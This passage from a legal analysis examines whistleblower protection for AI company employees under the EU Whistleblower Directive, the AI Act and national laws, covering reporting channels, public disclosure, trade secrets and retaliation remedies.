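Suppose an employee of the hiring company reports the company's own tool to the AI Office, but a national authority supervises that tool. AIWI believes the employee keeps the protection despite the mistake. That would be sensible, since workers can hardly be expected to know how powers are divided between Brussels and 27 national systems. The Directive also obliges national authorities to pass on misdirected reports. But Article 6(4) refers to "relevant" institutions and does not expressly allow for a mistake about which one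 is relevant. The employee should therefore send the report to the national authority as soon as the AI Office declines it, or to both at the start.

The other weakness is that Article 6(4) and the Irish provision on EU institutions cover only reports of breaches, not of dangers that break no rule. The Dublin tester has a strong claim to protection when warning the employer that a lawful model endangers people, but may lose that protection by sending the same warning to the AI Office, the body best able to understand it. The tester would do better to use an Irish channel and ask the recipient to forward the warning there.

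### Reporting in Germany

The Munich tester can report to the general federal reporting office, which the Federal Office of Justice runs in Bonn. It takes any report that German law doesn't assign to a more specialised office, such as the one at the financial regulator. An office for reports of AI Act breaches therefore already existed when lawmakers added the AI Act to the list of covered laws in July 2026.

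The Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, supervises most AI systems in Germany, but it is not one of the external reporting offices in the whistleblower act. The courts have been strict about reporting channels, so if an employee writes only to the Bundesnetzagentur, the message may not count as an external report under the act.

According to a Bundestag paper, the federal office first checks that the person and the alleged breach fall within the act and that no exception applies, such as the one for classified information. It then considers whether the report offers enough evidence and leads for an investigation. If it does, the office decides on follow-up measures, such as handing the case to the authority responsible for the subject.

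The federal office would almost certainly need to pass on a report about the missing cybersecurity test, because only the Commission can enforce Article 55. The Directive requires national authorities to send reports they can't handle to the competent authority, securely and within a reasonable time, and to inform the reporting person without delay. But it defines a competent authority as a national one. A separate clause covers transfers to EU bodies, but only "where provided for under Union or national law". It would be odd for the federal office to keep a report that nobody in Germany can act on, but the tester can't assume that the office will automatically send it to the Commission.

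A transfer also takes time and lets more people see the report. For a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office is usually the better first choice. A worker may still want to copy in the federal office because, as Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht explains, German law normally protects a later public disclosure only if the worker has first made an external report under the act without success. It is debatable whether a report to the AI Office alone would meet that condition.

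### Reporting in Ireland

In Ireland, ministers designate many "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, to receive external reports, each on its own subject. To report to one, a worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's area and that the information is substantially true. This is a slightly higher standard than for reporting to an employer.

The AI Office of Ireland, which the Irish act of July 2026 set up to coordinate enforcement, would be a natural recipient for reports about AI systems. But new bodies aren't automatically added to the list of prescribed persons, so a worker should check that the office is on the current list before writing to it. Even if it is listed, the office could not enforce Article 55 against the testers' company.

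A worker who can't tell which body is responsible can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. The commissioner passes the report to a suitable recipient and handles it directly only if there is none. This makes the commissioner the safest Irish choice for the Dublin tester, particularly for a warning about a lawful model, because no regulator is obviously responsible for such a warning.

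### Staff, caseload and results

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports its tool has received, or whether any led to an investigation. Its known inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that the companies had disclosed, so they provide no evidence about the tool.

Some people at leading AI companies seem to want a dedicated reporting channel. In a 2025 AIWI survey, one insider wanted a channel where they could feel certain that sharing information was authorised and appropriate. Another thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing more routine. However, AIWI campaigns for such channels, and two anonymous comments can't show how many employees would use one.

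Three people can probably manage the intake, since only a few companies develop the most capable models. Investigating the reports will be harder, because the evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in August 2026, also has to examine models, assess companies' risk reports and deal with the summer's break-ins. A worker who specifies which test is missing, and where the company keeps the record of it, will take up much less of the unit's time than one who gives a general warning.

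The German federal office has published enough data for outsiders to assess its work. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office* summarises research by Ralf Kölbel, a criminologist at the University of Munich, who had access to all the case data from July 2023 to December 2024. He also examined a random sample of 272 reports and interviewed the staff who handled them.

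| German federal office, first 18 months | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received | 2,212 |
| Forwarded to other authorities | 342 |
| Of these, sent to prosecutors | 108 |

The staff initially thought 63% of the reports described something punishable, but forwarded only about 15%. No sanctions had followed by the end of 2024. Some may still follow, because eighteen months is a short time for a criminal case and the office can't impose sanctions for the breaches itself. The gap between 63% and 15% is more worrying for a tester, because a report about a general-purpose model achieves nothing in Germany unless the office forwards it.

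A reporting person may be able to find out what happened to their report. An authority refused to let a man inspect its file on a report he had made in March 2025, but the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, an administrative court, held that he was entitled to see it. If other courts follow this judgment, a tester who hears nothing useful after three months could ask for the file and check whether anyone sent the report to Brussels.

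## When may a worker go to the press or the public?

If the Munich tester reports the missing evaluation to an authority and the authority takes no appropriate action in time, the tester can go to a newspaper and keep the Directive's protection. Article 15 also lets a worker go public without reporting first if the breach may be an urgent or obvious danger, or if reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless.

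As examples of going public, the Directive's recitals mention contacting elected officials, civil society organisations or trade unions and posting on social media, as well as talking to journalists. A tester who sends the manager's message to a member of parliament or an AI safety charity will probably have to meet the conditions of Article 15, even if this feels more discreet than calling a reporter. Asking a union for advice is different, because the Directive leaves national rules on consulting unions in place.

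### The decision path

Under the conditions that the European Union set in Article 15 and the related definitions, a worker can ask four questions in order:

1. Do I have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers? If not, Article 15 doesn't protect me.
2. Have I already reported to an authority, and did the deadline pass without appropriate action? If so, I can go public.
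3. If not, do I have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest"? If so, I can go public now.
4. If not, do I have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or would have little prospect of getting the breach dealt with? If so, I can also go public now.

A worker who answers no to the last three questions should report to an authority and wait.

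Koivula and Koch write that an earlier internal or external report can allow a worker to go public. Article 15 is stricter, because an internal report alone is not enough. A tester whose company ignored a report still has to report to an authority before going public, unless the breach is dangerous enough or reporting to the authority would be unsafe or unlikely to get the breach addressed.

### Why a lawful danger does not qualify

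The Directive defines a public disclosure as making "information on breaches" available to the public, and Article 15 refers to a danger that "the breach" may constitute. So danger without a breach is not enough. A tester who knows that a model was lawfully released, but expects someone to use it against hospitals tomorrow, would have no breach to disclose.

National law can protect more public disclosures than the Directive does. Irish law applies its rules on public disclosures to every kind of wrongdoing it lists, including danger to health or safety, so the Dublin tester could go to the press about a lawful model if the danger were imminent or manifest. French law also covers threats to the general interest. The Munich tester would instead have to rely on the human rights criteria for freedom of expression.

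### A dangerous release next week

Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives novices effective help with shutting down a hospital's network, and that the safety filter doesn't stop it. Management has read the results and will release the model next Tuesday anyway. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the company to mitigate this risk, so a breach is very likely.

The tester has a strong case for going public immediately, because the danger is only days away, injuries to patients would be irreversible, and the authorities' deadlines are too long to help. Article 15 doesn't require the tester to try an authority first, but they should still send the results to the AI Office the same day. The Office might intervene before Tuesday, and a court that later weighs the tester's freedom of expression would probably count that report in their favour.

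The company might reasonably answer that it runs the model on its own servers and could switch it off if anything went wrong, but that wouldn't help patients who are hurt before anyone notices the attack. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, it can't make this argument, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The tester's protection could be disputed in some countries because the release hasn't happened yet. According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), several member states left out key parts of the definition of information on breaches, such as breaches that are "very likely to occur". An employer in one of those countries could argue that there is no breach to disclose until the release on Tuesday.

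### Can an unlikely catastrophe be "imminent or manifest"?

Now suppose the company has skipped mitigation that Article 55 requires, but the harm is much less certain. The tester again estimates a one in twenty chance of an attack on hospitals over five years.

"Imminent" describes how soon the danger could occur, and "manifest" describes how obvious it is. The worker has to show only one of the two. Neither word sets a minimum probability, and the worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may" constitute such a danger.

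The employer could argue that the tester could have reported to an authority and waited for an answer, because the risk of an attack in the meantime was small. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years, the chance of an attack is about 0.25% in the first three months and about 0.5% in the first six. This is a good argument if the model stays on the company's servers, because the company can still restrict it later.

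That argument is weak if the company is about to publish the weights. After publication, the company and the authorities can do little about the remaining risk, so a tester who waits three months loses the best chance to prevent the attack. It makes more sense to ask when that chance will disappear than when the attack will happen.

Article 15 supports this approach because it gives "a risk of irreversible damage" as an example of an imminent or manifest danger. Recital 80 goes further and lists such a risk as an alternative to that danger, but only the article is binding. When French lawmakers were transposing the Directive, *Amendement n° CL117* (Waserman, 2021) proposed adding the words on irreversible harm specifically to bring in the notion of risk, and it passed.

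There has to be a limit, though, because almost any safety breach carries some tiny chance of killing someone. If that were enough, workers would hardly ever have to report to an authority first. A court would probably weigh the probability and scale of the harm together, and look closely at the evidence. A one in twenty chance of attacks on hospitals should qualify if repeatable experiments support it and the model's weights go online next week. A one in a million chance that rests on a general argument about advanced AI almost certainly shouldn't. It is unclear where a court would draw the line between these two cases.

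### Safety testing that gets worse over time

A company might cut its testing period from six weeks to three, then to four days, and drop a few evaluations with each new model. No single release looks alarming, but at some point the company is probably no longer using the state-of-the-art evaluation methods that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. An employee may well then have a breach to report.

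The employee would struggle to show an imminent or manifest danger, because without the tests nobody knows whether the models are dangerous. It seems unfair that a company can make a danger less obvious by not looking for it. The employee can still report the missing tests to the AI Office. A list of the tests the company dropped, with dates, would make a strong report.

The employee should make clear that the tests themselves are missing, not just the paperwork. The European Union names documentation duties as an example of ancillary rules. If an authority closes a report as clearly minor, that can count as appropriate action, and the employee then couldn't use the authority's inaction as a reason to go public.

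The position changes if the employee later finds a test result showing a serious danger, or learns that managers are inventing results for tests that never took place. Faked records are evidence of concealment, which is one of the reasons in Article 15 for going public directly.

### Three months without a reply

Suppose the Munich tester reports the missing evaluation to Germany's federal reporting office, which acknowledges the report on 8 October 2026. By 8 January 2027 the tester has heard nothing more.

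Under the Directive, the tester can't be sure that this silence is enough. Article 15 depends on whether the authority took appropriate action, and the authority may have opened an investigation without telling the tester. It may also have extended its deadline to six months. The conditions on danger and on hopeless reports protect a worker who has reasonable grounds for a mistaken belief, but the condition on earlier reports doesn't mention reasonable grounds. A tester who sensibly but wrongly assumes that nobody has acted could therefore lose protection.

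Before calling a journalist, the tester should write to the office to ask what it has done and whether it has extended the deadline. If the office doesn't answer, the letter will be useful evidence.

A tester can't necessarily go public just because the authority's answer disappoints them. Under recital 79, the standard is objective and depends on whether the authority properly assessed the allegation and tried to end any breach. An investigation still under way after three months will usually count as appropriate action, but closing the case without looking at the test records probably wouldn't. NEIWA complains that authorities lack clear guidance on what following up a report means, so workers can hardly be expected to know either.

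If the tester also reported to the company, the company's deadline may pass months before the authority's. Article 15 joins the two deadlines with "or", so the tester could argue that one missed deadline is enough to go public. But recital 79 describes a breach that remains unaddressed despite both reports, so it is safer to wait for the authority.

A worker who goes public after the AI Office misses a deadline should also be protected, given Article 6(4), but this is uncertain because Article 15 refers to reports made under the chapter on national authorities. Reporting to the AI Office and a national authority on the same day reduces the uncertainty.

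### When reporting to an authority seems pointless

Article 15 gives examples of when a report is unlikely to get a breach dealt with. Someone may conceal or destroy the evidence, or the authority may be colluding with the company or involved in the breach.

These examples concern the circumstances of a particular case. A worker who only points out that the AI Office is short of staff, or that the German federal office forwards few reports, will therefore probably not meet the condition. An engineer who knows that a manager has ordered the deletion of test logs has a much better argument. The company could still reply that an authority might have secured the logs quietly, while a newspaper story would have warned everyone involved.

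A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the AI Act in the testing phase. A worker who sees dangerous testing inside a laboratory could cite this remark, which suggests that a report would achieve little. But the company would cite it as evidence that there was no breach.

The risk of retaliation needs to be specific too. Nearly everyone who reports an employer runs some risk, so the condition would exclude almost no one if any risk were enough. A worker might meet the condition if the authority could not investigate without revealing who sent the report. That is harder to argue about the AI Office, because its reporting tool accepts anonymous reports.

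### Germany, France and Spain

Section 32 of the Bundestag's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023) protects people who go public after an external report if the authority took no suitable action or if they received no feedback about such action. The Munich tester could therefore rely on the authority's silence once the deadline has passed. German law is stricter about incorrect information, which it prohibits people from disclosing publicly, but it fines only those who knew that the information was wrong.

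In France, people who learned of a danger at work can go public if it is imminent or manifest, including where there is a risk of irreversible harm. For people who learned of it elsewhere, whom the Directive doesn't cover, the danger must be serious and imminent.

Spain is the most generous of the three towards people who talk to journalists. Its 2023 law copies the conditions in Article 15 but drops them for anyone who gives information directly to the press while exercising the constitutional freedoms of expression and truthful information. Del Rey Guanter (2023) calls this a broad exception. A tester in Madrid could therefore tell a newspaper about the slow decline in safety testing without going to an authority first. The tester would still have to check the facts carefully, and a post on social media wouldn't qualify. Spanish courts have also developed protection from the same freedoms,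 which covers matters of public interest more generally (Sáez Lara, 2023).

Under Article 15(2) of the Directive, the normal conditions don't apply to people who go directly to the press under specific national rules protecting freedom of expression. Sweden has such rules in its constitution. They prevent public bodies from punishing employees who give information to the media for publication, but they don't bind most private employers. An engineer at a private AI company in Stockholm therefore gains much less from Article 15(2) than a civil servant does.

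Other countries have made the conditions harder to apply. The European Commission found that several had left out the Directive's examples, such as a risk of irreversible damage, and that a few had wrongly defined the danger or the risk of retaliation. Where the law leaves out irreversible damage, a worker would find it harder to argue that an unlikely catastrophe qualifies.

### Should workers be free to go straight to the press?

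The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public service broadcasters, told the Commission in April 2026 that the conditions are too restrictive. It believes they create legal uncertainty and discourage sources, which weakens investigative journalism. It argues that independent media should be "safe havens" for whistleblowers because they have editorial standards and are legally accountable for what they publish. It also wants the Directive to use the same definition of media as the European Media Freedom Act, the EU law that protects journalists' sources.

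The Directive lets a worker report directly to an authority without reporting internally first, and a worker who cites imminent danger needs only reasonable grounds to believe it exists. The EBU therefore overstates the requirements when it refers to a duty to exhaust internal channels and prove imminent danger. Its complaint is more accurate about some national laws, because several countries wrongly make workers report internally first.

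When the Directive was still a proposal, News Media Europe's *Whistleblower directive* criticised it for allowing disclosure to the media only as a last resort and on unclear terms. The European Federation of Journalists' *Open letter to European Institutions* added that editors already protect against improper disclosures by checking facts and deciding what to print. This is a good argument for treating a newspaper differently from a social media post, a distinction Article 15 itself doesn't make.

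The conditions exist mainly because an employer or authority can usually fix a problem faster than a newspaper can. The Council of the EU (2019) encouraged internal reports on the ground that they help resolve risks early. Publicity can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In interviews for the EESC (2026), Latvian business representatives described companies whose reputations suffered from allegations that investigators never confirmed. Danish authorities said media disclosures can complicate criminal investigations.

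Going public is also risky for the worker. Danish unions told the EESC that they often advise caution, because workers can lose control of the case and find it harder to prove retaliation later. But Danish civil society groups cited problems in health care and finance that media investigations fixed after internal channels had failed to. French journalists complained that the waiting periods are too long when the public needs to know something quickly.

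The case for reporting to an authority first is fairly strong at AI companies, because the authority can study a dangerous capability without making public how to use it. The weakness is the time limit, since a company can release a model, and sometimes its successor, before the authority has to answer. If the German rule on missing feedback applied throughout the EU, workers would at least know when they can stop waiting.

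Lawmakers may not take up that idea soon. NEIWA's recommended amendments don't cover the conditions for going public, and Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, expected the Commission to finish its overdue evaluation only by the end of 2026. The Commission could clarify much of this without new legislation by publishing guidance on what counts as appropriate action and when a risk of irreversible damage is serious enough.

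## Do trade secrets and confidentiality agreements stand in the way?

An AI company can't use a confidentiality agreement or its trade secret rights to punish a worker for a protected report, as long as the worker reveals only what they reasonably think is necessary to show the breach. This condition matters in the AI industry because a file that proves a breach may also contain information that a competitor or a criminal would pay for.

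### What counts as a trade secret

Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943*) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trivial information doesn't count, and neither do the skills and experience that employees gain in their normal work.

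Maienza writes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how its developer trained it, not in the source code, so developers increasingly rely on trade secrets alongside or instead of patents. But *Transparent AI* (2023), a law article on the AI Act's disclosure duties, points out that some technical details of AI don't qualify as trade secrets.

| Material | Is it a trade secret? |
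|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost certainly, unless the company has published them |
| Training methods | Usually, unless researchers in the field already know them |
| Unreleased capabilities | Usually, until the company announces them |
| Detailed evaluation results | Often, but open to dispute |
| A message cancelling a safety test | Probably not |

Whether evaluation results are trade secrets is disputable, because a finding that a model helps novices attack hospitals may be more embarrassing to the company than useful to a competitor. The company could cite recital 14 of the Trade Secrets Directive, under which information has commercial value if its disclosure is likely to harm the company's business interests. The tester could reply that the same recital requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and that hiding a breach isn't one. That is a good reply for the finding itself,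 but a full report usually also shows how the company tests its models and how capable they are, so a tester should assume that the report is a trade secret.

Information that isn't a trade secret can still be confidential under the worker's contract. The message that cancelled the test is an example.

### How Article 21 lifts liability

Under Article 21(2) of the Whistleblower Directive, people who make a protected report or public disclosure are not considered to have breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and incur no liability for it, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that sharing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. According to the recitals, these restrictions include loyalty clauses and non-disclosure agreements, and the protection covers civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability.

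If the company sues anyway, the worker can ask the court to dismiss the case under Article 21(7), which covers claims over trade secrets, defamation, copyright, data protection and breach of secrecy. Under recital 97, the company should have to prove that the worker doesn't meet the Directive's conditions. Member states must also penalise companies that bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers.

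Article 21(7) also makes a disclosure that meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive, which permits disclosures that EU or national law allows.

Koivula and Koch write that workers may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. The Whistleblower Directive contains only the first condition. The second resembles a separate exception in the Trade Secrets Directive, and a worker needs that exception only if the Whistleblower Directive doesn't apply. A tester who reports a breach out of spite can therefore still disclose a trade secret if this is necessary to expose the breach.

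### How much is necessary?

A whistleblower may need to disclose documents even though the AI Office can demand the company's records itself. The Office has to know that something is wrong before it can ask for the right file, and an unsupported allegation is easy to dismiss. Accepting a company's argument that disclosing documents is never necessary would therefore defeat the purpose of Article 21. The argument is stronger for material that the Office could easily obtain once it has read the report.

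Workers don't have to judge this perfectly, because reasonable grounds are enough. But under recital 91, the protection doesn't cover "superfluous information" that they had no reasonable grounds to reveal. If a tester attaches a training recipe that has nothing to do with the breach, the company may be able to take action over the recipe, but not over the rest of the report.

Whether a disclosure is necessary may also depend on who receives it. An official checking whether a safety filter works may need the exact prompt that defeats it, while newspaper readers need to know only that testers defeated it in a few minutes. A tester could therefore be protected for sending the prompt to the AI Office but not for publishing it.

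### The report, the prompts and the weights

Suppose the Munich tester's company did run the cybersecurity test before release. The model failed, so managers loosened the company's criteria and released the model with a weak filter. The tester wants to send the AI Office evidence that the company breached Article 55 of the AI Act.

The tester can send the evaluation report. It shows the results and the criteria that managers changed, and without it the AI Office would have only the tester's account. If an appendix describes how the company trained the model, the tester should leave the appendix out but tell the Office that it exists.

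Disclosing the full prompt set is harder to justify. The set might contain thousands of questions and the model's answers, including some questions that get past the filter. The evaluation report already shows how the criteria changed, so the prompts add little. They would matter much more if managers had replaced the difficult questions with easy ones to make the model pass. Even then, the tester could start with a few examples from the old and new versions and say where the company keeps the rest. If the AI Office then asks for the full set through its secure inbox, the tester will have a much better reason to think that disclosing it is necessary.

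The tester should not send the weights, because they are among the most valuable things the company owns and the Commission can require access to the model to evaluate it. The Commission needs to know which version to examine, and the tester can identify it in a sentence.

The same goes for an engineer who reports that the weights are poorly protected. A screenshot of the access settings proves this as well as a downloaded copy would, and it creates no new security risk.

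### Employers' security concerns

Companies have good reasons to worry about insiders who copy files. No court can undo a leak of a model's weights, and prompts that defeat a safety filter are dangerous if they spread before the company fixes the filter. A security team that sees a large download can't tell whether a whistleblower or a thief is responsible, and Article 55 requires the company to protect the model in either case.

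A company may restrict access to its most sensitive files, and block and investigate unusual transfers. None of this prevents a worker from describing a breach to an authority, but an investigation into a download may reveal who made a report. One solution is for the security team to secure the files and then refer any sign of a report to the company's reporting office, without telling the managers accused in the report.

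Employers have much less reason to object to reports to regulators than to leaks, because a regulator can examine material under a duty of secrecy, whereas publication can help competitors copy a system. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish between such reports and leaks. Giving staff a safe way to send documents to the company's own reporting office also makes them less likely to take the documents home on a private phone.

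### Documents the worker was not supposed to have

Article 21(3) deals with how the worker got the information. Testers who are allowed to open an evaluation report can copy it and take it out of the building, even if their contract says that all documents belong to the company.

Under recital 92, the protection also covers workers who read a colleague's emails, open files they don't normally use, take pictures of the premises or enter places they don't usually have access to. These actions might otherwise lead to a civil claim or a disciplinary penalty.

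The Directive's protection does not cover obtaining information through a "self-standing criminal offence", such as hacking or physical trespass, for which the worker remains criminally liable under national law. The difference between protected and criminal access may be small in practice. Opening a folder that the company left accessible to all staff is probably safe, but guessing a manager's password to open the same folder could be a crime. In Germany, for example, overcoming access protection to get data meant for somebody else is an offence.

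It is less clear what happens if a country makes it a crime to copy trade secrets without permission. If that counted as a self-standing offence, whistleblowers would have little protection when they copied documents containing trade secrets. The examples in recital 92 suggest that lawmakers had in mind offences that are wrong for some other reason, such as breaking into a computer.

A worker who commits an offence to get information doesn't necessarily lose protection for reporting it. Recital 92 preserves the defence in Article 21(7), so a tester could face prosecution for hacking and still defeat a lawsuit over the report itself.

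Koivula and Koch advise workers to photograph a screen with a personal device whose Wi-Fi is turned off, rather than take a screenshot, which the employer may detect. But this puts confidential material on a device that the company can't secure. A note of the file's name, date and location may be enough. They also warn against improperly removing or deleting files. Deleting the company's copy is rarely necessary to reveal a breach, so Article 21 wouldn't normally excuse it.

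### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act, headed "Confidentiality", requires the Commission, national authorities and others "involved in the application of this Regulation" to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain in their work, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. It does not prohibit workers from reporting, even if they share company information with the AI Office. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows no changes to Article 78 in the July 2026 amendment.

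A company could argue that the confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act covers its compliance staff because they are also "involved in the application" of the Act. This argument is weak, because Recital 167 presents the duty as a way to build trust between authorities. Article 78 also makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing. However, an outside expert who examines a model for the AI Office must keep what they learn confidential.

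Article 78 of the AI Act mostly helps whistleblowers. It requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete data once they no longer need it. Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive also requires member states to ensure that national authorities use reported trade secrets only for proper follow-up. A tester can cite both rules if the company claims that reporting to an authority did as much harm as a leak.

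Gauci believes that Article 78 gives companies too much power to withhold information, because authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and companies can claim secrecy with little proof. The concern is reasonable, but the "strictly necessary" limit applies to what authorities request, not to documents that a worker sends unasked. A whistleblower can therefore help an authority obtain information that a company refuses to provide.

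Gauci also cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a credit scoring company could not decide for itself whether trade secrecy outweighed a person's right to information. An authority or court had to weigh the two interests. The case concerned data protection, but the ruling makes it harder for an AI company to argue that information must stay secret just because the company has labelled it "confidential".

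People outside the AI Office may see a confidential document. Under Article 78, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A company whose AI system the Office supervises can also see parts of the Office's file before the Office rules against it. A tester should therefore remove names and download stamps that reveal who copied a document, and tell the Office about any other details that could identify them.

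### Employment and severance contracts

Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit the rights the Directive gives. German and Irish law both make such clauses void.

A departing engineer in Munich might be offered three months' pay to sign a contract with four clauses:

- **Keep company information confidential.** The clause is valid for ordinary secrets such as customer lists, but the company can't enforce it against a protected report.
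- **Never criticise the company.** The engineer can still report a breach, however badly the report reflects on the company. The clause may still restrict general criticism.
- **Tell the company before contacting an authority.** This is void for reports under the Directive, because workers have a right to go straight to an authority.
- **Take every dispute to private arbitration.** The company can't use this to keep a future retaliation claim out of court, because Article 24 specifically includes arbitration agreements made before a dispute.

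The company also can't reclaim the three months' pay over a protected report, because that would penalise the engineer for using a right they can't sign away. Threats to cancel shares or options raise the same problem.

The directive is less clear on whether a worker can settle a retaliation claim after it arises. Article 24 covers "any agreement", which could include a settlement. But the only arbitration agreements it mentions are those made before a dispute, and a ban on settlements would force workers to fight every case to the end. A court would probably let a worker accept money for a past dismissal but not let the company buy silence about a breach.

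If an engineer reports a breach of the AI Act today, Article 21 applies even if they signed their confidentiality agreement earlier, for example in 2023. The Commission passage that Creatives Unite quotes also concerns when the worker reports, not when they signed.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, US Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024 about the risk that its non-disclosure agreements would hinder whistleblowers. In 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security failures that could let others acquire the technology. The bill would protect some warnings about lawful conduct, whereas Article 24 protects only rights under the Directive.

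Irish law also goes further than the Directive on confidentiality clauses. It voids any clause that prohibits a disclosure protected by the Irish act, including a disclosure about a danger that breaks no rule. The Dublin tester can therefore warn the employer or a suitable Irish authority about a lawful but dangerous model despite a confidentiality agreement. The Munich tester's agreement probably still applies to such a warning outside the company, although a court would have to weigh the agreement against freedom of expression.

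Asking for advice can also be risky for workers, because Article 21(2) lifts liability for reports and public disclosures, and a private conversation with a charity is usually neither. The Trade Secrets Directive lets workers share trade secrets with their representatives, such as a works council, if the representatives need the information to do their job. Koivula and Koch also describe Third Opinion, an AIWI service where insiders can anonymously ask experts questions without revealing confidential information.

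### Does Article 5(b) cover lawful conduct?

Under Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" should cover some legal conduct, since they would otherwise add nothing to "illegal activity".

German employers criticised this broad exception before lawmakers adopted it. BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), a joint article with the employers' association BDA, called the planned protection "unduly strong" and said it would cover irregular behaviour as well as crimes and illegal activities.

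Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 supports the broad reading. It covers disclosures of "professional or other misconduct", and the government's notes on the bill include the example of a company that uses child labour in a country where this is legal. The act requires only that the disclosure be suited to protecting the public interest, so the worker's motive matters less than under the EU text.

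The Munich tester could use this exception after revealing that the company had lawfully released a dangerous model, but they would have to persuade the court that the release was misconduct. That would be difficult if managers had studied the results carefully and reached a different conclusion, and easier if they had told customers the model was harmless when they knew it wasn't. The recitals leave room for courts to excuse someone who had "every reason to believe in good faith" that they met the conditions, so a court might forgive an honest mistake, but the tester can't count on it.

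If the tester won on this point, Article 5(b) would block only the remedies in the Trade Secrets Directive, such as an order to stop the disclosure or pay damages. It doesn't prohibit dismissal, so the tester would still need employment law or freedom of expression to challenge losing their job. In that challenge, they could point out that a court had found the disclosure justified.

The Dublin tester has a simpler defence against a trade secret claim. The Trade Secrets Directive also treats a disclosure as lawful if national law allows it, and the Irish act allows protected reports of danger.

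### Classified and privileged information

Article 3 of the Whistleblower Directive leaves the rules on classified information in place. Classified information is information that EU or national law requires people to protect for security reasons, so a company can't classify an evaluation by marking it "top secret". But if a government has classified the results of a cyber test it ran with a company, a tester who sends them to the AI Office could be prosecuted and could not use Article 21 as a defence.

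The Directive leaves member states responsible for national security and excludes certain reports about defence and security procurement. It doesn't exclude every report that concerns security, so a worker can still report that a commercial model lacks protection against hackers. National laws also need checking. The Research Council of Finland's *What is the scope of application of the Whistleblower Act?* lists classified documents, certain defence procurement and information covered by lawyers' duty of secrecy among the Finnish act's exclusions.

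Legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients, could be a bigger obstacle to reporting at AI companies. A company might send every worrying test result to its lawyers and call the whole file privileged. The lawyers' advice on whether a release is legal may well be privileged, but a test result that existed before anyone asked for advice normally doesn't become privileged because someone copied in a lawyer. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that in the Commission's competition investigations, privilege doesn't cover communications with in-house lawyers. National rules differ, and the Court hasn't decided whether this exclusion also applies under the AI Act.

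The tester should therefore send the original test results and leave out the lawyers' emails. The Directive also preserves medical confidentiality, so a worker at a company that makes medical AI should leave out patient records. People in other professions with secrecy rules, such as auditors, can disclose protected information if that is necessary to reveal a breach.

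## What remedies follow retaliation, and do they fit AI jobs?

If the Dublin tester reports the missing cybersecurity test and the company dismisses them a month later, the company must prove it had a good reason unconnected with the report. If it can't, the Directive entitles the tester to full compensation. But national law decides what that compensation includes, and many AI workers would lose more in company shares than in salary. In April 2026 an Irish court left such shares out of an ordinary dismissal award.

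### What counts as retaliation

Article 19 of the Directive bans "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts. It lists fifteen examples, among them dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a bad reference, ostracism and referral to a psychiatrist.

In the directive's recitals, the European Union extended the ban to retaliation that an employer encourages or tolerates, including retaliation by colleagues. If the tester's team stops inviting them to meetings and the manager knowingly lets it happen, the company can be liable.

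Courts recognise these milder forms of retaliation. Transparency International reports that a municipal police officer in Italy who reported wrongdoing faced disciplinary action, lower duties and a hostile workplace, and that a court eventually found this was retaliation. Two other decisions awarded Fiona O'Neill significant compensation against the Waterford Intellectual Disability Association. Grogan, an Irish employment lawyer, describes them as a reminder that unlawful treatment is not limited to dismissal or formal discipline. But NEIWA warns that indirect retaliation, such as a stalled career, is particularly hard to prove.

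### The steps of a claim

A claim has five steps:

1. The tester shows that they made a protected report.
2. The tester shows that they suffered harm, for example by producing the dismissal letter.
3. The court presumes that the company acted because of the report.
4. The company has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".
5. If the company fails, the court orders a remedy.

The tester therefore doesn't have to prove what the manager was thinking. Lawmakers shifted the burden of proof because employers have more power and resources to document their reasons. Doherty (2025) notes in *Protected Disclosures* that Ireland made the same change in its 2022 amendments.

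Timing can still defeat a claim, as it did for the German sales representative. The company can show that it decided on the dismissal before the report, or that the person who made the decision didn't know about it. Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor* cites a Czech ruling from October 2025, in a case against the state drug agency, that protection starts only when the worker submits the report. Testers should therefore keep proof of when they sent the report.

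They also have to act quickly. A German worker normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court.

### How good must the company's reason be?

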